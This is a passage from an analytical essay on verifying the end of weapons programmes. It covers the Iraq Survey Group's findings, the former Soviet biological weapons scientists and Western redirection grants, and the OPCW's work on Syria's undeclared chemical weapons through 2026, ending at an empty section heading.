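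In 2001 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Huwaysh, one of Saddam's own officials, to help it buy what he understood to be very precise machine tools. He suspected that Saddam might be restarting the old weapons programme, though he had no concrete evidence. He knew that centrifuges needed such tools, that the two men behind the request had worked on the programme and that Saddam was taking a new interest in nuclear scientists. The employees who had chosen the machines told the Iraq Survey Group that they were cheap Taiwanese models that tended to break. Iraq had also declared the machines to the UN.

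### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Survey Group concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it "progressively decayed after that date". It "found no evidence to suggest concerted efforts to restart the program". Iraq had not rebuilt its uranium processing plants, and the investigators found no continuing work on enrichment or weapon design. But they found that Saddam "did express his intent to retain the intellectual capital" of the old programme, and several senior Iraqis assumed he would restart it once sanctions ended.

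Unlike the inspectors, the investigators could go anywhere, read captured files and question people who no longer had to fear the regime. But many of those people were in custody or hoping for favourable treatment, which gave them a reason to deny everything. Looters had also stripped many of the factories. Even so, the American-led team had little reason to overlook a weapons programme, because the United States had gone to war expecting to find them. Kay, who led the search at first, said in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong" (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

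The finding that skills had decayed is less certain than the finding that there was no programme. The Survey Group inferred the decay from the state of the factories, the fall in the economy and what scientists told them. It did not test what anyone could still do, and some work had kept old skills in use. Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, who had led the weapon design group, ran a project from 1999 to build an electromagnetic gun that could shoot down aircraft. It employed several of his former colleagues, and he meant it to train younger physicists. Al-Sadi thought the gun was worthless and that someone had probably invented the project to get money. In late 2002 Sa'id was applying for another job, and the Survey Group thought he would hardly have needed one if he had been running a revived bomb programme.

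### Why the scientists were poor evidence

Before the 2003 war, analysts had to decide whether Iraq had an active weapons programme. The presence of its scientists was weak evidence of one. A state that wanted a bomb would have kept them, but so would a state that had given up on one and needed engineers, especially if it restricted foreign travel.

A likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance of making an observation if the programme exists, divided by the chance of making the same observation if it does not. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it:

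new odds = old odds × (chance if revived ÷ chance if not revived)

Suppose an analyst starts by thinking that there is a 30 per cent chance of a revived programme, which is odds of 3 to 7. All the numbers in this example are invented. She learns that the old experts are still working for the state. She thinks this 98 per cent likely if the programme has been revived and 90 per cent likely if it has not:

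3/7 × 0.98/0.90 = 0.47

Odds of 0.47 to 1 are a probability of about 32 per cent, so the discovery has raised her estimate by two percentage points. The table shows how much each of the other observations would change her estimate on its own, again starting from 30 per cent.

| Observation (all numbers invented) | Chance if revived | Chance if not revived | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
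| Experts still work for the state | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 32% |
| The state secretly buys dual-use goods | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Centrifuge specialists vanish from their listed workplaces | 50% | 2% | 25 | 91% |
| Three months of inspections find nothing | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 8% |

Information about people can therefore be strong evidence if it concerns something that a live programme would change. A list of names and workplaces is most useful when inspectors return and find that a whole group has moved. Learning that the experts had gone would also have been informative, because with these numbers their absence would be five times as likely without a programme as with one.

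Iraq's past concealment was a good reason to find the inspections less convincing. If the analyst thinks Iraq hides things well enough that inspectors would miss a real programme 60 per cent of the time, three months without a discovery should lower her estimate only to about 21 per cent. If she thinks they would almost always miss it, her estimate should barely change, but finding nothing is still no reason to raise it.

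She would also be wrong to multiply all the ratios together as though the observations were independent. A government evading sanctions to build rockets would have made secret purchases, employed former nuclear engineers and given inspectors evasive answers. Once she has allowed for the rocket programme, she should learn little more from each further sign of it.

### The danger once sanctions ended

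Some people who worried about the scientists argued that Saddam could wait, and the absence of a live programme does not refute that. *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Fisher's report of a discussion at the Washington Institute before the war, called know-how Iraq's most important remaining asset. It proposed that the UN refuse to lift sanctions until Iraq had allowed several dozen key scientists to move abroad with their families.

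The Iraq Survey Group's findings partly support this view. In its summary, the group judged that Saddam wanted to recreate his weapons capability after sanctions ended and the economy recovered, mainly to counter Iran, though he intended to concentrate on missiles and chemical weapons. Its head, Charles Duelfer, said sanctions were already "in free fall" by 2001. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* reported that President Bush said after the report came out that Saddam had been "a real risk", while Democrats read it as describing a diminishing threat. The two readings are compatible if Iraq's capability was declining while the obstacles to rebuilding it were also weakening.

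The seriousness of the risk depends on how long a restart would have taken. Iraq would have had to redevelop its centrifuge manufacturing, build thousands of machines, learn to operate them and produce tonnes of uranium feed. It had done none of this successfully before 1991, when it had more staff and better suppliers. Producing the fissile material would probably have taken longest, so keeping the weapon designers together would have saved little time. Inspectors could also have found the large factories and foreign orders, provided they were still in the country. The IAEA intended its monitoring to continue indefinitely, but it had already lapsed for four years after 1998.

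If Iraq had obtained stolen or smuggled plutonium or highly enriched uranium, it would have depended mainly on its weapon designers and engineers to build a bomb. Fisher's report warned that no verification system was likely to detect the import of a small quantity. The report acknowledged that there was no evidence of such an import, and the Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad. The possibility of such an import was the strongest reason for moving scientists out of Iraq, although they would have taken their skills to another country.

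The invasion ended the prospect of Saddam rebuilding the programme, but it also removed the employer that had kept the scientists in place. Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* summarises what the Survey Group reported about them in 2005. American redirection programmes had identified about 400 to 500 relevant people from all the weapons programmes, and an official said they had reached the overwhelming majority. The number who still caused concern was small and shrinking as their skills deteriorated. The investigators knew of only one former weapons scientist who had helped insurgents or terrorists, and had no reports that a foreign government had successfully recruited any. They still warned that "one or two individuals with the right skills" could make a large difference to someone else's programme.

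## The Soviet biological weapons programme and its former staff

After 1991 the state could barely pay the scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme, and foreign governments worried that other states might hire them. In Iraq, the concern was that the state kept employing its weapons scientists. Western countries responded to the Soviet case with large-scale redirection, paying former weapons staff to do civilian research. Russia closed only part of the programme and refused to let British and American inspectors into its military institutes.

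### A weapons programme inside civilian institutes

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union was already planning a larger weapons programme when it signed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 edict that ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that would bring genetic engineering into weapons work. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, so the weapons work could be hidden among real civilian research. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme had five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

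The government classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons, because the programme was about to become illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. The official documents from the period are still secret, and most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat staff who defected or who talked after 1991. The civilian half of the programme is therefore much better documented than the military half.

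The Soviet leadership may have expanded the programme partly because it did not believe that the United States had ended its own in 1969. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that American intelligence ran a deception operation in the late 1960s that falsely implied a secret American programme. Zilinskas thinks that Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet work, probably argued that the Americans had only moved their programme to companies and universities. Without the documents, this is conjecture. But the Soviet Union had no way to check whether the American programme had ended, and there was no agreed way for the United States to prove it.

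### What visitors saw

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with his information, and Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit. The British weapons inspector David Kelly (2002) describes in *The Trilateral Agreement* how the two sides first had to negotiate the length of the visits, the team's size, the conditions of access and even the boundaries of each site. The delay gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

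The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk its hosts kept it out of parts of the main building, claiming that those areas were under quarantine. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad the hosts said that test chambers were agricultural equipment. The visitors could tell that many of these answers were false because they had chosen sites that Pasechnik knew well. The same answers might have been harder to challenge at a site that no defector had described.

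A Soviet team visited four American sites in return that December. It saw storage bunkers, derelict weapons-filling lines and partly dismantled test chambers left over from the American programme, which had ended 22 years earlier, and claimed that the United States had kept a mothballed capability. David Kelly calls this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. The ruins could still support the claim, because visitors cannot tell from a disused building whether its owner plans to use it again.

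Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme in 1992 and publicly admitted that it had broken the treaty. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States concluded the Trilateral Agreement, which was meant to open the remaining sites. Some visits followed, but British ministers gave Parliament two different accounts of them. One said that experts had visited five non-military sites, beginning in November 1992 (Hansard, 1994). Another said that there had been visits to four sites, in October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1999). Neither account included a military site. David Kelly writes that the agreement "failed dramatically" because Russia would not account fully for the old programme and refused access to the military institutes.

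No treaty body could take over when the visits stopped. The United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, and in December 2001 it tried to end the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). Four months later, the US government declined to certify Russia's compliance with the convention, which held up American money for dismantling Russian weapons.

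The clearest closure was that of the production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan inherited the plant at independence, gave it up and let the United States help dismantle it. The institutes that had developed the weapons were in Russia, where Kazakhstan could not close them.

### Why the work was hard to move

Closing a site may remove more capability than the loss of its equipment would suggest. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who has studied the former Soviet programme, argues that success in developing biological weapons depends on how managers organise the work, how the programme is structured and the social setting in which staff work. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* finds the same constraints in much smaller efforts, including those of South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. A group with good scientists may still fail if they do not share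 what they know, or if managers change the plan too often for anyone to learn from the last attempt.

Her evidence includes the difficulty of moving work between the Soviet programme's own sites. These sites belonged to the same state, so rivalry between firms or governments cannot explain the difficulty, as it partly could for Collins's laser builders. She argues that some of the skill belongs to a team working in a particular place, so a new site has to develop its own practice even if it receives the instructions. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of the former production site in Kazakhstan, similarly attributes the necessary skill to the staff's accumulated experience, which money, recipes and equipment could not replace.

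Ouagrham-Gormley adds that secrecy makes these problems worse, because people in a covert programme are allowed to talk to fewer colleagues. The Soviet clearance system, for example, kept even senior scientists ignorant of each other's work. A state that secretly restarted its programme at a new site, with only some of its old staff, would have to cope with both the move and the secrecy.

Her argument is less reassuring about the Russian military institutes, which stayed at their original sites. It may also apply less to civilian skills that have since become routine, such as Dennis's example of copying DNA, which laboratories now do by machine. But a laboratory that buys the machine would still need a working team and would still face the organisational problems she describes.

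The civilian teams began to break up as state funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994 and senior scientists' pay dropped below $50 a month. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, estimated that about 60,000 former Soviet specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles had skills that another country might want, including about 10,000 in the chemical and biological fields. He thought that perhaps a third were still doing weapons work, another third had retired or gone into business, and the rest were looking for civilian uses for their skills, largely on foreign grants. One institute that had worked on missile defence shrank from more than 10,000 employees to 2,500 and rented out four floors to sellers of leather jackets and furs.

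If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, these headcounts understate the loss. A laboratory that keeps a third of its staff may have lost most of its working teams, even though those who stayed are still skilled scientists.

### The fear that scientists would sell their skills

In the early 1990s, officials in Washington commonly estimated that about 500 former Soviet scientists were a proliferation concern: 200 in nuclear weapons, 200 in rockets and 100 in chemical and biological weapons. They counted people who could lead a programme. Schweitzer thought the estimate was badly wrong, because most countries that wanted such weapons already had leaders and needed specialists, engineers and technicians to solve particular problems.

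An individual recruit can be valuable even if skill belongs to teams. He is most useful to a country that already has a competent team and is stuck on a problem he has solved before, and much less useful to one that has to build a team around him. A 1996 National Academies review warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage. Fuchs's papers helped the Soviet bomb programme, but it already had a large staff who could use them.

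### Paying scientists to stay

The main response was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to create it in 1992, and it began work in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Scientists who had worked on weapons proposed civilian research projects, the member governments chose which to fund, and the Center monitored the work. It paid the scientists directly rather than through their institutes, which might be months behind with wages. Most projects lasted one or two years.

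The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* reports about 74,000 participants at more than 900 institutions, and over $860 million spent on about 2,760 projects. Life sciences received $234 million of this, a little over a quarter, for 702 projects involving about 10,000 biological specialists, more than 7,000 of them in Russia. According to ISTC's *Fact sheet*, the Center had paid $569.4 million in grants to more than 76,000 scientists by December 2017, or roughly $7,500 each over 23 years.

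The programme was less intensive than these totals suggest. According to the ISTC annual report, the Center paid 27,104 people $47.3 million in 2004 for work equal to 9,012 full-time years. The average participant therefore spent about a third of the year on a project and received about $1,750. That was a useful sum in Russia at the time, but participants still had most of their working time available for other employers.

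The grants were short because Western and Russian officials wrongly expected the economic crisis to last only a few years, after which the state or private industry would take over the payments. Schweitzer, the Center's first executive director, acknowledged that many projects ended with their first grant. Much of the research was too basic to interest companies, and the Russian government could not afford it.

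### Ball and Gerber's survey

Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to measure whether Western money made scientists less willing to work for a state of concern. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes their survey of 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. The survey asked whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied and been turned down, and 38 per cent had never applied.

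About a fifth said they would. Among scientists with Western grants the share was 12 per cent, compared with 25 per cent among those without. Grants from Russian sources made no such difference. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while those who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing than the rest. (Ball gave the overall share as 21 per cent. With half the sample in each group, shares of 12 and 25 per cent would give 18.5 per cent overall, and the summary of her lecture does not explain the difference.)

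With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is harder to say that the grants caused it. Western funders may have chosen scientists who already had foreign contacts, good prospects and no wish to move to North Korea. The result for Russian grants makes this explanation more plausible, because if money alone kept scientists at home, Russian grants should have done so too. Working with Western colleagues may also have changed the scientists' attitudes, which Russian grants could not do. Comparing scientists who won Western grants with those who applied and failed would help to separate the two explanations, since both groups wanted Western work. But only about 72 people in the sample had applied and failed, and the published figure of 25 per cent combines them with people who never applied.

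The survey also left out the people who mattered most for nuclear weapons, because the atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Many respondents had never worked on weapons. Those who said they would consider a job in Iran might not have taken one, and the job need not have involved weapons. Some respondents may have hidden their willingness, while others may have exaggerated it so that the grants would continue. The State Department paid for the study out of its ISTC programme, and the paper concluded that such programmes worked and needed more money. These problems do not make the figures of 12 and 25 per cent wrong, but the figures measure attitudes and cannot be used to forecast how many scientists would leave.

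### The recruitments that came to light

The evidence of actual recruitment is thin. In 1998 two American journalists found the business cards of Iranian officials at several former biological weapons institutes around Moscow. The institutes' leaders admitted the visits but denied any interest in the work. Two interviewees said they knew about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran, and a microbiologist said the Iranians had bluntly asked him to go back to making weapons. The offers were as high as $5,000 a month, at least a hundred times what a senior scientist had earned at the low point of the early 1990s. Schweitzer, who was visiting the same institutes at the time, found the details vague.

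Some scientists offered their skills to other governments. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that in March 1992 he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow because he was desperate for work. A year later he approached the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia, but reportedly received no reply. The Pentagon adviser Andrew Weber told Issues in Science and Technology that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

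The record for missiles is stronger. Arms Control Wonk (2010) treats it as established that Russian engineers helped Iran's missile programmes.

Nuclear weapons programmes seem to have recruited very few foreigners. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, notes that the feared exodus never happened, although Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were all working on nuclear weapons and presumably needed expertise. She found that successful programmes almost always rely on their own citizens, many of whom they first send abroad to train. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while Western programmes concentrated on Russians who might leave. Parrish and Robinson (2000) had already raised concerns about training Iranians, noting that in July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in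 St Petersburg on national security grounds. Know-how can also spread without any weapons scientist changing employer, as the South African suppliers who worked for Khan show.

The absence of an exodus does not show that redirection prevented one. If Carrigan is right, there was little demand for foreign nuclear scientists anyway. That may not hold for biology, since the Iranian approaches around Moscow suggest at least some demand. Successful secret recruitment would also leave few traces, particularly if a scientist gave advice on a short trip or by e-mail without emigrating. As Arms Control Wonk notes, the Center knew how many scientists it had helped but not how many it had missed.

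### Whether the grants kept weapons teams together

As early as 1995, the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) raised the opposite problem. It thought that the Center had made a good start, but warned that most of the scientists still worked for weapons institutes and might work on weapons during any time their grants did not cover. A National Academies review repeated the warning. In 2004 the average participant spent only a third of the year on a project, but the figures do not record what participants did with the rest of their time.

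GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) called for the US Department of Energy to reassess its parallel scheme, which paired former weapons scientists with American companies. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in a sample of 97 projects did not claim any weapons experience. They received about $10 million, or 40 per cent of the pay, according to Bellona (2008). About 15 per cent of the scientists were born in 1970 or later, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008), and so were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

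Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which is more troubling for a programme meant to reduce a threat. FEDweek reported that the money also helped keep the institutes running. According to Ritchie, a weapons complex lasts only while it has money and recruits, and the grants may have supplied some of both.

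The department's officials disputed the count, telling Solar Daily that by their records more than half of the participants had weapons-related experience. Both sides put the share close to half, so they disagreed more about whether that was enough than about the facts. Scheinman (2008), testifying to Congress for the department, accepted many of the auditors' recommendations.

Another defender of the aid told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that even if it had helped Russia's military institutes, they were a much smaller threat to the United States than the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea, because "we're not on the verge of war" with Russia. That judgement looks weaker since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Adriaan van der Meer, who then ran the Moscow centre, credited it with creating a civilian research community almost from nothing, in a country where 85 per cent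 of scientists had once worked in military laboratories.

The case for the grants is strongest in the early 1990s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* criticises the programmes' overall results but notes that for a time American money was the only or main income of some weapons scientists. The projects also gave foreigners a reason to visit institutes that had once been secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reported that the resulting relationships might themselves do much to prevent proliferation.

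Both sides may be right, because the grants had two inseparable effects. A scientist who stayed at his institute was less likely to work for Iran and more likely to be there if Russia restarted its own programme. Whether the grants were worthwhile depended on which danger was greater, and Western governments in the 1990s were much more worried about scientists working for Iran. Russia has since left the Center. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* attributes the lack of protest in Moscow partly to the rise of the security services and the scientists' loss of political influence.

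### The military institutes up to 2026

The three main military institutes, at Sergiev Posad near Moscow, Kirov and Yekaterinburg, took no part in this opening. The Kirov institute descends from a Red Army laboratory founded in 1933, which moved several times before and during the Second World War. In 1979, an accident released anthrax in Yekaterinburg, then called Sverdlovsk. The December 2025 version of the U.S. Treasury sanctions list gives all three addresses for a single body, the Defence Ministry's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute, so the organisation has outlasted the Soviet Union by more than three decades.

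The US State Department assessed in a compliance report, quoted by The Geopost, that Russia "maintains an offensive [biological weapons] program", and cited the 48th Institute as an example of a Soviet-era site that Russia was modernising. Russia denies having such a program. Since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have contradicted Yeltsin's admission by describing the Soviet programme as purely defensive.

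The published evidence is mainly about buildings. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported, from satellite images, a large expansion at Sergiev Posad that began after the invasion of Ukraine. The Post counted ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet of space, as quoted by the Lowy Institute, and several had features of laboratories for extremely dangerous pathogens. Russia had already discussed the construction publicly. In April 2024 the head of the Sergiev Posad institute, Sergei Borisevich, told a military newspaper that a new research cluster would help the country respond faster to biological threats, according to Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show unusual expansion at closed Soviet biolaboratory near Sergiev Posad*.

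Those images are weak evidence of a weapons programme, for the same reason that Iraq's scientists were. A state needs high-containment laboratories to develop vaccines and detectors against dangerous pathogens as well as to develop weapons. The construction shows that Russia is spending money on the site, so its staff probably have equipment and work, unlike the Biopreparat scientists of the 1990s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the position "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because outsiders did not know what went on inside the institutes. Satellite images cannot show this, so inspectors would need to see the laboratories and records and talk to the staff. Russia refused that access in the 1990s.

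## Syria: what verified destruction of declared chemical weapons missed

Syria admitted inspectors to its chemical weapons sites, whereas Russia never admitted foreign inspectors to its military biological institutes. From 2013, inspectors verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but the declaration was incomplete. Outsiders therefore risked mistaking the end of the declared programme for the end of the whole programme. This was the opposite of the error in Iraq, where American analysts had inferred a weapons programme that did not exist.

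### What Syria declared and gave up

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives estimates of 1,144 to 1,466 deaths. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. The United States threatened air strikes, and under American and Russian pressure the government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the convention.

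Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have all been destroyed abroad, and that inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared.

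Destroying chemical weapons in Syria during a civil war was an achievement, but it dealt only with the declared programme. According to Al-Bab (2025), people on social media took the OPCW's certification to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

### How doubts about completeness grew

The Assad government later acknowledged that its first declaration was incomplete. A government may add to a declaration to correct an honest mistake, or because inspectors were about to find what it had left out. According to Al-Bab, some of Syria's omissions may have been unintentional, but suspicions of deliberate concealment grew, and in 2016 the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, complained about the problem in a scathing report.

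From 2014 an OPCW group called the Declaration Assessment Team questioned Syria about gaps in its declaration. The OPCW has since reported 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical warfare agents and munitions that Syria either did not declare or could not account for. The OPCW kept reporting to its member states every month after the declared stock had been destroyed. In its 152nd report, in May 2026, it still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

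Inspectors could confirm that Syria had destroyed the chemical weapons it declared without vouching that its declaration was complete. Keeping these two findings separate was a sound way to handle an incomplete declaration. However, inspectors could not make Syria answer their questions, and they could not tell from the open issues where to look for anything undeclared.

### Attacks after the declared stock had gone

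Chemical attacks continued after 2014. The OPCW's governing council linked Syria to three attacks at Ltamenah, on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that the government attacked civilians in Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017, and that there was a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. At first a joint OPCW–UN body investigated who was responsible, but in June 2018 the OPCW's member states gave the organisation its own team to do this. The OPCW found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, according to The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*.

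Chlorine has many lawful civilian uses, so a chlorine attack does not show that a government kept anything from its old programme. Sarin, by contrast, is a weapon, and all the sarin and ingredients that Syria declared should have been out of its hands by the end of 2014. A government that used sarin in 2017 must therefore have hidden some of its chemicals, made or bought more, or both. The attack alone does not show which of these happened, so it is not enough to distinguish a retained stock from a retained skill in making sarin.

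In July 2020 the council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in the March 2017 attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this and refused to cooperate with the team investigating the attacks, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). In April 2021 the member states suspended several of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote. The suspension penalised Syria for its incomplete declaration, but it did not bring inspectors any closer to finding the missing weapons while Assad stayed in power.

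Russia, Assad's ally, rejected the findings both before and after he fell. In September 2026 its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the process for more than a decade and said Russia had "reasonable doubts" about findings attributed to the former government (The National, *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*, 2026). At the same meeting, he pointed out that armed groups had repeatedly held large parts of the country and that Islamic State fighters had also used chemical agents (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

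That is a fair reason to investigate each attack separately and to be careful when deciding who left a chemical in an area that changed hands, but it poorly explains aerial bombs, which are of little use to a group without aircraft. The complaint about delay also looks weaker now that inspectors have found weapons Syria had not declared.

### Access after December 2024

Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria's obligations under the convention did not change, but the new authorities wanted the old programme exposed. OPCW teams began visiting in March 2025. By June, UN officials were reporting full access to sites and personnel, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The inspectors had also met the new head of the SSRC, the state research centre central to the old programme.

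Besides the 26 locations that Syria declared, the OPCW has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work. These need to be checked, and some may turn out to have had no role. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them.

Some of the first physical evidence came from decaying, buried barrels. Inspectors sampled them in August 2025, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Samples taken from the same barrels in January 2026 contained a second agent. The results show that somebody had buried chemical warfare agents, but not when, or whether they were still usable.

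The authorities also gave the inspectors 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. By November the total had passed 100,000 pages, a Syrian minister told the OPCW's annual conference. Syria's representative said in November 2025 that inspectors had also interviewed at least nine witnesses, according to Ammon News, and the OPCW later reported several rounds of interviews with former chemical weapons experts. The interviews and document work continued when fighting in the region stopped site visits in March 2026, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

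After visits resumed, a team went in May to several high-priority undeclared locations on the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages of documents. Some of the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The match links the weapons to the former government's arsenal and makes the earlier findings against that government harder to dismiss, though it does not prove who carried out a particular attack.

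In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage facilities where it was keeping what had been found. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. These bombs were empty, so they are better evidence of concealment than of an arsenal ready for use, although press reports described the discoveries as large quantities of lethal weapons.

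### What changed when the government stopped obstructing

The inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for more than a decade before they gained the chance to investigate by visiting sites Syria had never declared, taking samples there, reading the programme's own papers and questioning people who had worked on it. It is hard to tell how much the interviews alone contributed, because the OPCW lists them together with samples and documents as the basis for its judgements. Each type of evidence can help to check the others. For example, a former employee may remember a site that a document mentions only by a code, and a sample can show whether that account is plausible.

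Iraqi scientists had reason to fear the authorities if they spoke. Former Syrian staff no longer have to fear Assad, but they may fear prosecution. Eighteen suspects, including senior officers, were in custody by October 2026. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that accountability is "a measure of nonrecurrence", and victims have a strong claim to it. But a chemist who helped hide a stock may keep quiet if his evidence could convict him. The new government also has an interest in making the old one look as guilty as possible, which is another reason to check testimony against physical evidence.

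Access to Syria has not yet allowed inspectors to resolve the questions about its declaration. Nineteen issues were open in June 2025, and the same number were open in September 2026, despite the finds in between. Foreign Minister Asaad al-Shaibani blames landmines, damaged sites and records that Assad's government hid or destroyed. An undeclared bomb in a warehouse proves that the declaration was wrong, but inspectors cannot infer from it how many such bombs there were. To establish the number, they need production and transfer records or consistent recollections from several people.

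The OPCW's council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026 without certifying that Syria's declaration was complete. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all three of the earlier demands first, and by May 2026 it had completed none. But in November 2025 the member states had authorised the council to take progress into account. Restoring the rights rewarded Syria's cooperation, which seems reasonable, since the new authorities could open sites and hand over papers but could not account for everything their predecessors had hidden.

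A change of government also creates dangers. Under Assad, the main worry was that the state had hidden weapons. Now there is also a risk that thieves or armed groups will reach them before inspectors do. In January 2026, inspectors and Syrian officials visited sites near Aleppo to look into the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Sabrina Dallafior, who became the OPCW's director-general in July 2026, says the most urgent task is to assess the sites of greatest proliferation concern, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

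Destroying weapons quickly can also destroy evidence. In October 2025 the OPCW's council approved faster on-site destruction, in exceptional cases, for weapons too dangerous to move or guard. Russia objected that this would set a dangerous precedent. The OPCW says the plans must preserve evidence of chemical attacks, which should avoid part of the problem South Africa created when it shredded its papers before inspectors could use them.

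### The work in late 2026

In early November 2026, almost two years after Assad fell, inspectors found what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. Dallafior announced the discovery later that month in a speech praising Syria's cooperation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) also covered the speech. Syria wants a joint timetable for finishing the inspections and destruction. At the pace of the first 14 months, visiting a hundred locations would take nearly six years, although the inspectors chose to visit some of the most important ones early.

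The OPCW may not be able to keep up even that pace. Syria says repeated Israeli attacks have sometimes forced inspectors to cancel visits. On 23 November Dallafior told member states that a quarter of the organisation's €83 million annual budget was missing. She did not name the United States, but she had told staff by email that the organisation's largest contributor had not paid in full for 2026. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, attributes the shortfall largely to missing American payments. By October the United States had paid 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). That left €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the roughly €20 million shortfall.

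Inspectors had waited more than ten years for a cooperative government in Damascus, but their organisation then ran short of money. Dallafior said that it would pause operational work in December, including deployments to Syria. Yet in September the American representative had told the Security Council that a separate trust fund covered the expected costs of the Syria missions for 2026 and 2027.

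### Retained stocks and retained skill

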